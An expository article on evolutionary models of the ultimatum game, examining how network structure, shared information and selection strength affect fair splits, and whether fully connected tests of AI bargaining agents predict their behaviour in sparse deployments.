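# Fair splits among AI bargaining agents: how the interaction network changes them, and whether fully connected tests mislead

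## The ultimatum game, interaction graphs and fully connected tests

In the ultimatum game, a two-player bargaining game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player takes the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing and the game ends. Economists and biologists use the game to study fairness, because a responder can punish a stingy offer only by giving up money. It is also a simple test for AI agents that will have to divide things such as a profit margin or computing time among themselves.

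Suppose a developer tests a set of bargaining agents by letting every agent deal with every other, and they settle on near-equal splits. The developer then deploys them where each agent deals with only four or five regular partners. The splits may no longer be near-equal. Equally, agents that split unfairly in the test might have split fairly in deployment. Evolutionary models, in which the more successful strategies spread through a population of simple simulated players, give a reason to doubt that test results carry over. Page, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that selection favours the lowest offers when the population has no spatial structure. On rings and lattices, where players meet only their neighbours, offers settled at about 34 per cent of the sum, according to the summary of that work by Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011) in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*.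 If AI agents followed the same pattern, a fully connected test would make them look less fair than they would be in use. They may not follow it, because a language model does not arrive at its offers the way these simulated players do.

### Rules and payoffs

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, set the sum to 1 and describe a player by two numbers, written (p, q). The offer, p, is the share the player gives away when proposing. The acceptance threshold, q, is the smallest share the player accepts when responding. A deal goes through when the proposer's p is at least as large as the responder's q. When two players meet once in each role they have two sums to divide, and four things can happen:

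| Offers that go through | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − p₁ + p₂ | 1 − p₂ + p₁ |
| Only player 1's | 1 − p₁ | p₁ |
| Only player 2's | p₂ | 1 − p₂ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 has the strategy (0.4, 0.3) and player 2 has the strategy (0.2, 0.1). Player 1 offers 0.4, which is above player 2's threshold of 0.1, so player 1 keeps 0.6 and player 2 receives 0.4. Player 2 then offers 0.2, which is below player 1's threshold of 0.3, so neither player earns anything from the second sum. In total, player 1 earns 0.6 and player 2 earns 0.4, which together is half the money available.

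Had player 1 accepted the 0.2, the totals would have been 0.8 and 1.2. Rejecting lowers player 1's total by 0.2 and player 2's by 0.8, which puts player 1 ahead instead of behind. That is a loss for an agent that looks only at its own earnings, but a gain for one that compares itself with its partner. This is one reason the way agents revise their strategies matters so much.

*The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2008) adds up the payoffs an agent gets from playing each of its partners. Two agents with the same strategy can have very different totals just because one has more partners.

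The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that one exists wherever the responder's threshold matches the proposer's offer, so a fifty-fifty split qualifies as well as a very unequal one. Theorists narrow these down by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Once the proposer has made an offer, a responder who cares only about money does better to accept any positive amount than to refuse it. A threat to refuse is therefore not credible, and the proposer needs to offer only the smallest positive amount. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, with p and q both close to zero. How close they are depends on the step size between allowed offers. Schank and Miller allow offers only in tenths, so the predicted offer in their simulations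 is 0.1.

### What people offer

People's mean offers, however, usually lie between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and people often reject offers below 20 per cent, as Sinatra and colleagues note. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent, with 16 per cent of offers rejected. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* found an average offer of 42.3 per cent across 97 observations from 42 articles. Drawing on several pooled analyses, Schank and Miller put the mean offer at 41.5 per cent and the mean acceptance threshold at 27.1 per cent. The most common offer is exactly half the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent of offers are for a tenth of the sum or less.

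Schank and Miller find the gap between the average offer and the average threshold puzzling, because it seems that proposers could offer less. The spread of thresholds among responders makes the gap less puzzling. In the data they present, the rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at one half. If the line ran exactly from certain rejection at zero to none at one half, a proposer offering 0.2 would keep 0.8 in two games out of five and average 0.32. An offer of 0.4 would average 0.48, and an offer of one half would average 0.5, the highest of any offer. So a proposer who cares only about money may still offer half if enough responders refuse less. The same is true of an AI agent, so its offers alone are not enough to tell whether it prefers fair splits or expects refusals.

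The human benchmark also varies across societies, with mean offers ranging from 25 to 57 per cent according to Iranzo and colleagues. It also depends on the design of the experiment. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share when the sum is larger, and that responders are less willing to accept under the strategy method, in which the experimenter asks them in advance what they would accept instead of showing them an offer. A developer who asks an agent for the lowest offer it would accept may therefore get a different figure from one who sends it low offers and records its responses.

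### Who can meet whom

An interaction graph represents agents as points and has a line between each pair that can bargain. In a fully connected graph of six agents, each agent has five possible partners and there are 15 lines. Biologists use the related term "well-mixed", which *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* defines as a fully connected graph with identical weights, so that every pair counts equally. A population is not well-mixed if its agents can meet anyone but bargain mostly with a few partners.

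Removing most of the lines leaves six. Agent A deals with B, C, D and E, B also deals with C, and E also deals with F.

- An agent's degree is its number of partners. A has degree 4, B, C and E have degree 2, and D and F have degree 1. The average is 2.
- Clustering is the share of an agent's pairs of partners who are also partners of each other. A's four partners make six pairs, and only B and C deal with each other, so A's clustering is one sixth. B's clustering is 1, because its two partners, A and C, deal with each other. E's is 0.
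- A hub is an agent with far more partners than the average. A is the nearest thing to one here.

A graph is sparse when each agent has few partners compared with the size of the population. Six agents are too few to show this properly. The simulations by Sinatra and colleagues have 10,000 players with four partners each on average, which makes about 20,000 pairs, compared with nearly 50 million if every player were connected to every other.

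Sparse graphs also differ from one another. Sinatra and colleagues compare Erdős–Rényi random graphs, where most agents have close to the average number of partners, with scale-free graphs, where most agents have a handful of partners and a few hubs have very many. de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, grow a scale-free graph by adding agents one at a time and linking each to one, two or three existing agents, with a preference for those that already have many links. In a population of 500, the best-connected agent has about 20 partners. Schank and Miller instead divide agents into groups, and agents meet only members of their own group. The maximum group size is between 20 and 100 in most of their runs.

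If each agent plays the same number of games, connected pairs meet more often on a sparse graph than on a full one. For example, if 101 agents each play 100 games spread evenly over their partners, each pair meets once on the full graph, but each connected pair meets 25 times on a graph where every agent has four partners. Agents that remember past dealings therefore have much more shared history to use in the sparse case. A change in their offers could come from this repetition, the small number of partners, clustering or hubs.

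### Bargaining, learning and visibility

In a typical fully connected test, all the agents share one pool and often one record of results. This merges three networks that can differ in deployment: who bargains with whom, who copies or learns from whom, and who sees whose past deals.

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, in *Evolutionary graph theory*, worked out what happens when the bargaining and learning networks differ. Their players earn payoffs on an interaction graph and take over strategies along a separate replacement graph. As an example they use a game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give each partner a benefit b. When players who drop their strategy take a new one from the agents they can learn from, and successful agents are more likely to pass theirs on, selection favours cooperation if

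b/c > hg/l

where h is the number of agents a player plays with, g is the number it can learn from, and l is the number who are both. If a player plays with four agents and learns from the same four, the benefit must be more than 4 times the cost. If only one of the four is the same, it must be more than 16 times the cost. If the player plays with four agents but learns from 40, including those four, the figure is 40. With no overlap, selection never favours cooperation. More generally, when the overlap is small relative to either network, the population behaves as if it were well-mixed.

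This matters for deployed agents because they may learn from agents they don't bargain with. A company could have each of its agents bargain with four suppliers and then retrain all of them on the pooled transcripts. The bargaining network would be sparse but the learning network complete, so the fully connected test might be the better guide. The mathematics strongly suggests this for the ultimatum game but does not prove it, because it assumes that payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread, and the well-mixed limit above applies to games with two strategies, not a continuous range of offers.

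What players know about past deals can matter as much as whom they play. Nowak and colleagues let everyone meet everyone and varied only this knowledge. In their population of 100, a fraction w of the players learned of each accepted deal. A proposer then offered the smaller of its own usual offer, p, and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. With w at zero, offers and acceptance thresholds ended close to zero. As w rose, both moved close to one half. Players who accepted a low offer got less from proposers who heard of it, while those who refused gained a reputation for insisting on a fair share. This worked even if no two players met twice. Nowak and colleagues excluded strategies in which p plus the acceptance threshold, q, exceeded 1, because otherwise proposers with perfect knowledge of thresholds would end up offering nearly the whole sum.

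A fully connected test with a public record could therefore produce fair splits that disappear in a deployment where deals are private. The lattice results suggest the opposite error, and the developer would need to know what the agents could see to tell which error is more likely.

Information also has to reach agents that can use it. de Jong and colleagues gave their agents a reputation network separate from the bargaining network. After each game, the responder could report the offer it had received, and the report could travel a few steps, with less chance of arriving at each step. Even with 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received concerned one of its own bargaining partners, and reputation made no significant difference to the results. These results are not directly comparable with those of Nowak and colleagues, because de Jong's agents used the reports to choose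 partners, not to set offers.

### Habits and norms

A fair-split norm is a stable pattern in a population in which agents offer about half and reject much lower offers. A single model may offer half to every stranger entirely because of its training. Six copies of that model will then make six offers of one half, and the average will look like a norm even though no agent has responded to any other.

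Earnings do not distinguish the cases. As de Jong and colleagues observe, any strategy that everyone shares gives each player half the stake on average, because each player proposes as often as it responds. Players earn 1 each per meeting whether everyone plays (0.4, 0.3) or everyone plays (0.2, 0.1). When strategies differ, a player's earnings depend on what its neighbours play. A lone (0.2, 0.1) player among (0.4, 0.3) players earns only 0.4 per meeting, and a lone (0.4, 0.3) player among (0.2, 0.1) players earns only 0.6.

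Such a pattern persists mainly because of the thresholds. Among players with the strategy (0.4, 0.3), who offer 0.4 and refuse anything below 0.3, someone who cuts the offer to 0.3 earns 1.1 per meeting, so offers can fall to 0.3 but no lower without being refused. If every agent in a test offers half, no refusals occur and the thresholds stay hidden, so the developer has to send some low offers to find out whether the agents would refuse them.

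Having some agents that always play fair may also not be enough to make the others fair. De Jong and colleagues mixed learning agents with fixed agents that always played 4.5 on their scale, a value chosen to represent human behaviour. With the same 30 per cent share of fixed agents in a population of 200, the learners averaged 2.64 when the network did not change and 4.45 when agents could drop a partner and link to another. The learning method itself tends to lower offers, which exaggerates the shortfall in the unchanging network.

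## Set the baseline: offers when everyone can meet everyone

In a large population where everyone can meet everyone, offers fall for two reasons that reinforce each other. A responder that accepts an offer of 0.1 earns 0.1 more than one that refuses it, so low acceptance thresholds spread. Once most responders accept very little, a proposer that offers very little keeps more of the sum, so low offers spread too. This happens even if the players do no reasoning, as long as those with higher earnings leave more copies of their strategy, through offspring or imitation.

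Some fully connected populations still settle on fair splits. These exceptions matter to anyone who tests AI agents, because a test can easily match the conditions that produce them by accident.

### Two offers and two thresholds

Nowak and colleagues show the process in a reduced game where players can offer or demand only a high amount or a low one, both below one half. Take 0.4 and 0.1. That allows four strategies, but a player that offers 0.1 and demands 0.4 never earns more than one that offers and demands 0.1, and sometimes earns less, so it dies out. The other three earn these amounts when two players meet once in each role:

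| Player (offer, threshold) | Meets a stingy player | Meets a lenient player | Meets a strict player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Lenient (0.4, 0.1) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Lenient and strict players differ only when a stingy player offers them 0.1, which the lenient player accepts and the strict player rejects.

Replicator dynamics turn these earnings into growth rates. If a share xᵢ of the population uses strategy i, that share changes at the rate

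dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where πᵢ is what strategy i earns on average against the whole population, and π̄ is the average over all players. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks.

Suppose the population starts with 10 per cent stingy players, 30 per cent lenient and 60 per cent strict. Stingy players average 0.73, lenient players 0.97 and strict players 0.96. The stingy players die out because strict players refuse their offers, and the population seems to have settled on offers of 0.4. But by then the lenient players have gained slightly on the strict ones. They will gain again whenever a random change brings back a few stingy players, and between those times chance alone can change the proportions of lenient and strict players.

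Stingy players earn more than lenient ones once strict players make up less than a third of the population. With 5 per cent stingy, 70 per cent lenient and 25 per cent strict, average earnings are 1.06, 0.985 and 0.98, and the stingy players take over. High offers last only while there are enough strict players, but a strict player never earns more than a lenient one.

### The full range of offers

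Page and colleagues found the same outcome in a population without spatial structure, where players could choose any offer and threshold. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated how a population reaches that outcome. Their 100 players started with random strategies, and each played every other player once in each role. Players left offspring in proportion to their total earnings, and each offspring's offer and threshold differed from its parent's by at most 0.005. The average offer and threshold both fell close to zero.

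Offers and thresholds fall in turns. Suppose everyone offers about 0.4 and responders' thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.3. Nobody refuses anything, so selection does not act on the thresholds, but proposers gain by offering less. When offers fall to about 0.3, the most demanding responders begin to refuse them. A responder gives up about 0.3 with each refusal, so the highest thresholds disappear. The proposer loses about 0.7, so for a while proposers do better by offering slightly more. Once the demanding responders are gone, offers can fall again.

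Offers do not fall to zero, because random changes keep producing a few responders with higher thresholds, and proposers do better by offering a little extra than by risking a refusal. Page and Nowak put the final average offer at about 1 divided by the population size, or 0.01 for 100 players.

The baseline offer is higher in other models. Schank and Miller simulated well-mixed populations of 10,000 agents. When every agent started with an offer and threshold of zero, the mean offer ended at about 0.1, the lowest positive offer their model allows. When agents started with random strategies, it ended at about 0.2, with a mean threshold of about 0.11. Raising the mutation rate from 1 to 10 per cent added about 0.07 to the mean offer. A mean offer of 0.2 in a fully connected test is therefore not evidence of fairness, at least if agents can choose from only a few offers.

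### Small populations

Refusing a low offer can put a responder ahead of the proposer, but in a large population the proposer is only one rival among many. Suppose there are N players and one of them refuses an offer of x. The responder loses x and the proposer loses 1 − x, so the average earnings of the N − 1 other players fall by (1 − x)/(N − 1). The responder gains on the others only if

x < (1 − x)/(N − 1)

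which simplifies to x < 1/N. Nowak and colleagues cite this limit from work by the economists Huck and Oechssler.

With two players, a player benefits from refusing any offer below 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.2 with five players and 0.01 with 100. If a developer ranks six agents and keeps the best, an agent can improve its rank by refusing offers of up to about 0.17, but it would have almost no reason to refuse them in a pool of several hundred. A small fully connected test can therefore produce higher offers than a large one with the same kind of agent.

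### Knowing what responders have accepted

In the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, offers rose towards one half as more players learned which offers a responder had accepted before. The reduced game shows why a little information can be enough. Suppose players who normally offer 0.4 sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers and then offer it less, which lowers their average offer to such responders by an amount a.

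A strict player now earns a more than a lenient one when it meets anyone who normally offers 0.4. It still earns 0.1 less when it meets a stingy player. If s is the share of stingy players, strict players gain on lenient ones whenever

a(1 − s) > 0.1s

Even if a is only 0.01, this holds as long as stingy players make up less than about 9 per cent of the population. Strict players no longer slowly decline, which is what let stingy players in before. A population of only stingy players is still stable, so the result can depend on the starting mix. But Nowak and colleagues show that with occasional random changes, the fair strategy wins in the long run.

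Proposers also need a way to find out which responders will accept less. In the full simulation, they offered slightly less than usual about one time in ten.

### Offering what one would accept

Fair splits also evolve without any information about past deals if each player must offer exactly what it demands (p = q). In the reduced game, this rule removes the lenient strategy and leaves only stingy and strict players. Strict players win if they start as more than 40 per cent of the population.

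With a full range of offers, the population moves in two stages. Sinatra and colleagues work out the first by starting with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1. When two players meet, only the higher offer goes through. A player who offers x meets someone with a lower offer with probability x, and then keeps 1 − x. Otherwise it receives whatever its partner offers. Its average earnings are

x(1 − x) + ∫ₓ¹ y dy = 1/2 + x − 3x²/2

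The average payoff over all players is 1/2, so the advantage of offering x is x − 3x²/2. This is greatest at x = 1/3, where it equals 1/6, and it is negative above 2/3. The highest offers quickly disappear and the players cluster around 1/3.

They do not stay there, because bunching changes which offer is best. For any spread of offers, a slightly higher offer changes a player's earnings at the rate

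(1 − 2x)D(x) − F(x)

where D(x) is the density of players around x and F(x) is the share of players below x. The first term is the gain from partners who used to refuse the player's offer and now accept it. The player keeps 1 − x from each of them, instead of receiving about x. The second term is the cost of giving more to partners who would have accepted anyway.

When offers are spread evenly, D is 1 and F is x, and the two terms balance at 1/3. If all the players are instead within a band 0.1 wide, centred on 1/3, then D is 10 and F is 1/2 in the middle of the band. The rate there is about 2.8, so players earn more by offering more, and the whole band moves up towards 1/2. Page and Nowak derive the same rate for a narrow band. It reaches zero when the middle of the band is just below 1/2, at 0.475 for a band of this width. Their simulation with 100 players also ended close to 1/2.

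Sinatra and colleagues attribute the second stage to most players offering less than half by that point. This doesn't fully explain it, because the best offer would still be 1/3 if offers were spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. The offers must also cluster. The same paper covers players who want the same amount in either role (p = 1 − q). Among these players, offers around 2/3 spread fastest at first, and then offers fall to 1/2.

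Page and Nowak report that fairness evolves even when only a small fraction of players offer the minimum they would accept. A developer could cause this unintentionally, for example by instructing some agents to make only offers they would accept themselves.

### Weak selection and frequent random changes

The fall in offers also depends on how reliably higher earnings lead to more copies. *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) simulated 100 players with no reputations and no link between offers and thresholds. Everyone played everyone else once in each role. One random player then replaced its strategy, usually by copying another player. The probability of copying a given player was proportional to exp(wπ), where π is that player's average earnings and w is the strength of selection. With probability u, the player replacing its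 strategy instead picked one at random from the whole range.

When selection strength w is 0.1, a player who earns 1 is only about 5 per cent more likely to attract a copier than one who earns 0.5, but when w is 10, that player is about 148 times as likely to attract one. Under very strong selection, offers fell to the lowest positive amount available. Under weaker selection, the most common strategy was to demand more than zero and offer more than that demand.

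For some combinations of w and u, the mean offer was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the mean threshold between 0.2 and 0.35, the same ranges Rand and colleagues give for experiments with people. When strategies changed at random more often, selection had to be stronger to match these ranges.

When selection is very weak, the most common strategy can be calculated from Nu, the population size multiplied by the rate of random change. If Nu is 1 or less, it is p = q = 1/3. Above that,

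p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu)

If Nu is 2, for example, the offer is 0.375 and the threshold is 0.25. If Nu is 10, the offer is about 0.46 and the threshold is about 0.08.

When random changes are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so its success depends on how much it earns compared with a single random opponent. The trade-off is the same as in the first stage of the p = q case and gives the same answer, 1/3. When changes are frequent, a player faces every possible threshold at once. A responder accepts an offer of p with probability p, so the proposer earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is one half. Refusing an offer only loses money, so the best threshold is zero.

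Rand and colleagues also tested two predictions on 140 people, who played online for 40 cents. People who found it less clear who around them was successful offered more and demanded more. People who thought first impressions were less accurate offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model, though each is a correlation with answers to one survey question.

The match with human averages is less impressive than it looks, because it depends partly on how the model changes strategies at random. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2022), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: Why do people reject unfair offers?*, point out that a strategy picked at random from the whole range has an average offer and threshold of one half. Random changes therefore tend to raise offers and thresholds whenever selection has pulled them below one half. When they reran the model with random changes of at most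 0.1 from the old value, offers and thresholds were lower, and reaching human levels required weaker selection.

With no selection, the long-run average offer is one half only because that is the middle of the scale. A modeller can therefore produce any average between zero and one half by choosing the selection strength w.

Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that drift alone would not explain why the most common strategy is fair, and that smaller random changes give qualitatively similar results. Both sides can be right, because they disagree mainly about how high offers go. Noise keeps offers above zero, but the human averages are weak evidence that people's fairness evolved this way.

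The spread of human thresholds is harder to explain with the model. If refusing never brings a benefit, zero should be the most common threshold and higher ones should be steadily rarer. In the experiments that Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled, more people had thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5 than below 0.25. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, they conclude that this counts against every model in which refusing has no benefit, but they leave open explanations like the reputation model of Nowak and colleagues.

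### Reading a fully connected test

Tests of AI agents are likely to have this kind of noise. A developer who keeps the top earners after only a few deals each will often keep agents that were lucky, so selection is weak even if the developer looks only at profit. More deals per agent would strengthen selection and could lower offers, even if the interaction network stayed the same.

Near-equal splits in a fully connected test do not show that the agents have a lasting norm of fair splits. The splits may result from features of the test, such as a small population or a public record of deals. They may also result from the agents' habit of offering the minimum they would accept themselves, which is more likely to carry over to other networks. In most of the lattice simulations by Iranzo and colleagues, players with this habit (p = q) also ended up near one half.

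The theory predicts low offers in a large population with private deals and strong selection on earnings. Finding low offers in a test suggests that the agents respond to earnings roughly as agents in the models do, but agents that started with low offers and never changed them would produce the same final offers. The developer can distinguish the two cases by comparing the first offers with the last.

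The theory predicts falling offers only if something rewards higher earnings, such as retraining on profitable deals, replacing agents that earn little, or agents learning from their own results. A language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier deals cannot respond to its earnings. If nobody replaces it or changes its instructions, its offers in the last round should look like those in the first, however many agents it can meet.

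## Change only the graph: few neighbours, clustering and hubs

Simulated players who deal only with their neighbours usually end up offering much more than players in a fully connected population. But once players have four or more neighbours, offers stay high mainly where those neighbours also deal with each other or have other neighbours in common. If each neighbour instead leads to a different part of the network, offers can fall almost as low as under full connection, even when players have few neighbours.

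### Rings, lattices and random graphs

Page and colleagues placed players on a ring and on a square lattice. Wedgwood's dissertation, *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game* (2010), which Page supervised, repeated these simulations and added random graphs on which every player has the same number of neighbours. In each generation, players dealt with all their neighbours in both roles. A copy of either the current player or one of its neighbours then filled each position. Players who earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy differed slightly from the original.

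These are the averages for populations of 100, taken between generations 10,000 and 100,000:

| Network | Partners each | Mean offer | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 99 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Random graph | 8 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random graph | 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Cutting each player's partners from 99 to four made almost no difference on the random graph, but on the ring it roughly tripled the mean offer.

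The fully connected figures are for copies that differed from the original by at most 0.005. When Wedgwood allowed differences of up to 0.1, the fully connected mean rose to 0.32, higher than the mean for the ring with four partners. A comparison between graphs therefore means little unless the random changes to the copies are the same size on both.

On the square lattice, where each player deals with the four players above, below, left and right, the mean offer rose from 0.24 with 100 players to 0.31 with 2,500 and 0.33 with 10,000. Under full connection, the mean offer fell as the number of players grew. The lattice differs perhaps because a larger one has more room for patches of demanding players to form and spread.

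Iranzo and colleagues give a figure of 34 per cent for both networks in the original study, but it fits the lattice better than the ring. Wedgwood's ring with two partners reached 0.42, matching the result of Page and colleagues. The rings with four and eight partners ended below the 0.39 and 0.28 that Wedgwood extrapolated from the original study, possibly because offers were still rising when the runs stopped.

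Killingback and Studer (2001) also found fairer divisions in a spatial setting. They used a generalised ultimatum game that represents collaborations, so the effect extends beyond the standard rules.

### Why refusing pays among neighbours

When a player refuses a low offer in a fully connected population of 100, it sets back one of its 99 rivals. On a ring, where each player has two partners, refusing sets back one of the only two players who could take over its position.

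A player who offers 0.4 sits at the edge of a patch of similar players. Its neighbour on the other side is stingy, offering 0.1 and accepting anything. If the first player accepts the offer of 0.1, it earns 1.7 from its two neighbours, and the stingy player earns 2.3 from its own two. If it refuses, it earns 1.6 and the stingy player earns 1.4. The first player therefore earns 0.1 less by refusing, but more than the neighbour it competes with.

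The same reasoning gives the highest offer that can spread. Suppose the players in the patch are strict, meaning they offer p and refuse what stingy players offer. Two players of the same kind earn 1 each when they meet. When a strict player meets a stingy player across the edge, only the strict player's offer is accepted, so the strict player earns 1 − p and the stingy player earns p. Counting both neighbours, the strict player at the edge earns 2 − p, the stingy player at the edge earns 1 + p, and everyone further from the edge earns 2.

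Three players compete for the stingy edge player's position: that player, the stingy player behind it and the strict player in front of it. Together they earn 5, so the strict player takes the position with probability (2 − p)/5. The stingy edge player takes the strict one's position with probability (1 + p)/5. The patch tends to grow if

2 − p > 1 + p

which means p < 1/2. At p = 0.3, for example, the strict side gains a position with probability 0.34 and loses one with probability 0.26.

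Small patches do worse because more of their members face stingy players. Wedgwood gives the limits that Page and colleagues found for a pair, a long patch and a square block. The same calculation gives the limit for a lone player.

| Network | Strict players | Highest offer at which they tend to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, two partners | One | 0.26 |
| Ring, two partners | Two side by side | 0.43 |
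| Ring, two partners | A long patch | 0.50 |
| Square lattice | A block of three by three | 0.34 |

The block on the lattice has a lower limit than the pair on the ring because it has corners. A strict player earns 4 − p in the middle of a side, where it has one stingy neighbour, but only 4 − 2p at a corner, where it has two. A long straight edge on the lattice would still advance at any offer below one half. A patch on a ring has only two ends however large it grows, so the higher limit soon applies.

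All of this depends on players copying their neighbours. Suppose players on the ring still bargain with two neighbours but can copy anyone in the population. Strict players then have to earn more than the average stingy player, and most stingy players are far from the patch and earn the full 2. A patch of n strict players in a population of N now has higher average earnings only if

p < n/N

For two strict players among 100, the limit is 0.02 instead of 0.43. A company that retrains all its agents on pooled transcripts may therefore lose most of the benefit of a sparse network.

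### The number of neighbours and the overlap between them

A ring differs from a fully connected population in that players have few partners and those partners may deal with each other. Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, tried to separate these effects. They simulated between 1,000 and 10,000 players, with the same kind of local copying as in Wedgwood's runs. They let each population evolve for a million generations, averaged the offers and thresholds over the next million, and repeated this 100 times for each setting.

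Their first comparison was between a ring and a random graph on which every player has the same number of partners as on the ring. A large random graph has almost no clustering, because two partners of the same player rarely deal with each other. On the ring, clustering depends on the number of partners, k:

C = 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1))

This is 0.5 with four partners, 0.6 with six and about 0.64 with eight.

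On the random graph, offers were well above zero when players had very few partners, but fell much closer to zero when players had only a few more. On the ring, offers also fell as the number of partners grew, but much less steeply. Clustering rose at the same time, which may explain part of this difference, since it partly offsets the effect of the extra partners. For the same number of partners, offers were higher on the ring.

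Kuperman and Risau Gusman then gradually turned the ring into a random graph by swapping partners between pairs. If A dealt with B and C with D, then after the swap A dealt with D and C with B. Each swap leaves everyone with the same number of partners but tends to reduce clustering, because it breaks up groups who all deal with each other. The more pairs they swapped, the lower the offers were. Plotting the mean offer against clustering gave almost a straight line, both for players with four partners and for players with six.

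Their highest offers, on strongly clustered networks, were around one half, well above the 34 per cent on the lattice. The shape of the networks explains part of the difference. The lattice figure is close to the limit for a small block with corners, and no two partners of a lattice player deal with each other. On a ring, with either two or four partners per player, the ends of a long patch can advance at any offer up to one half. The length of the runs probably matters too, since a million generations give offers more time to rise than the runs in the table above.

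Clustering alone predicts offers poorly. A fully connected population has the highest possible clustering, 1, and the lowest offers. The square lattice and the ring with two partners both have zero clustering, yet Wedgwood's lattice of 100 players had a mean offer of 0.24, compared with 0.10 on a random graph with the same number of players and four partners each, as on the lattice. A player's partners on a lattice do not deal with each other, but they have other partners in common, which is also enough to keep a patch together. The swaps remove these shared partners as well as the triangles, so the straight line does not show which of the two raises offers.

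In a network where buyers deal only with sellers, there are no triangles, so clustering is zero even when the same few buyers all deal with the same few sellers. A developer who looked only at clustering would mistake such a market for a random graph. A better check is to count how many sellers two neighbouring buyers share.

When offers fell, responders' acceptance thresholds fell first. Kuperman and Risau Gusman describe this order for networks with little clustering, and it also holds in fully connected networks. A developer who tracks only accepted offers may therefore not notice a problem until responders are already accepting low offers.

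### How far two strict players can spread

To see why overlap helps, Kuperman and Risau Gusman worked out what happens when two neighbouring strict players appear in a large stingy population. They offer p and refuse what the others offer. The strict strategy tends to spread if the expected number of strict players in the next generation is more than two.

With four partners each, a strict player meets the other strict player and three stingy ones, and earns

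1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

A stingy player with no strict partner earns 4, one with a single strict partner earns 3 + p, and one with two earns 2 + 2p. These amounts are the same on both networks, but the networks differ in how many stingy players have one strict partner and how many have two.

On the random graph, the two strict players have six stingy partners in all, and each partner deals with only one of them. On the ring, they have four stingy partners. The two closest deal with both strict players, and the next two each deal with only one.

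| | Random graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Stingy players with two strict partners | 0 | 2 |
| Stingy players with one strict partner | 6 | 2 |

The formulas printed in the paper appear to count these outside positions on only one side of the pair. If everyone earned the same, the expected number of strict players should stay at two, but the printed formulas give 1.4. Counting both sides corrects this. On the random graph, the highest offer that can spread is then the solution of

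4(4 − 3p)/(17 − 3p) + 6(4 − 3p)/(19 − 2p) = 2

The first term is the expected number of strict players in the pair's own two positions, and the second is the expected number in the six positions around them. The equation simplifies to 11p² − 76p + 11 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.148.

On the ring, the condition is

4(4 − 3p)/(15 − p) + 4(4 − 3p)/(17 − 3p) + 2(4 − 3p)/17 = 2

Here the terms cover the pair's own positions, the two closest outside positions and the two further ones. The solution is about 0.287, nearly twice the limit on the random graph.

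An offer of 0.2 lies between the two limits. Each strict player earns 3.4 on either network. On the random graph, all six stingy partners earn 3.2, only slightly less, and each of them has three other partners who earn 4. The expected number of strict players falls from 2 to about 1.93. On the ring, the two stingy players next to the pair earn only 2.4, because both strict players refuse their offers, and the expected number rises to about 2.15. The strict players refuse six offers on either network, but on the ring four of the six come from the same two players.

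Another method gives almost the same limit for the random graph. Wedgwood applies an equation by Ohtsuki and Nowak that describes selection on random graphs when earnings have only a slight effect on who leaves copies. In a stingy population with four partners each, a few strict players who offer h tend to spread if

3/14 − 10h/7 > 0

which gives h < 0.15. For any number of partners k above two, the equation gives

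h < 3/(k(k + 1))

The limit is 0.25 with three partners, 0.15 with four, 0.07 with six and 0.04 with eight. This fits the steep drop that Kuperman and Risau Gusman saw on random graphs. For a deployment with little overlap, going from three partners to six could matter more than going from six to full connection.

These limits only roughly indicate where offers will settle. Kuperman and Risau Gusman call the calculation a first approximation because a pair that grows in one generation may not keep growing. They expect the long-run average to lie above the limit, since new strict pairs would otherwise keep pushing the average up. Wedgwood's average of 0.10 on the random graph was slightly below the limit, perhaps because two neighbours who both refuse the going offer rarely appear together when random changes are small.

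### When the graph makes little difference

The advantage of local interaction depends on how strongly earnings affect which strategies spread. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, simulated separate populations of proposers and responders on a lattice. When earnings had only a weak effect (weak selection), offers were fairer in general, and results did not differ significantly between local and global interaction. As selection grew stronger, local interaction led to fairer strategies than global interaction did.

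Near-equal splits in a noisy, fully connected test may therefore carry over to a sparse network because the graph has little effect. The splits on the two networks diverge when the developer selects strongly for profit. Proposers and responders never swap roles in this model, so it is closer to a market with fixed buyers and sellers than most of the other simulations.

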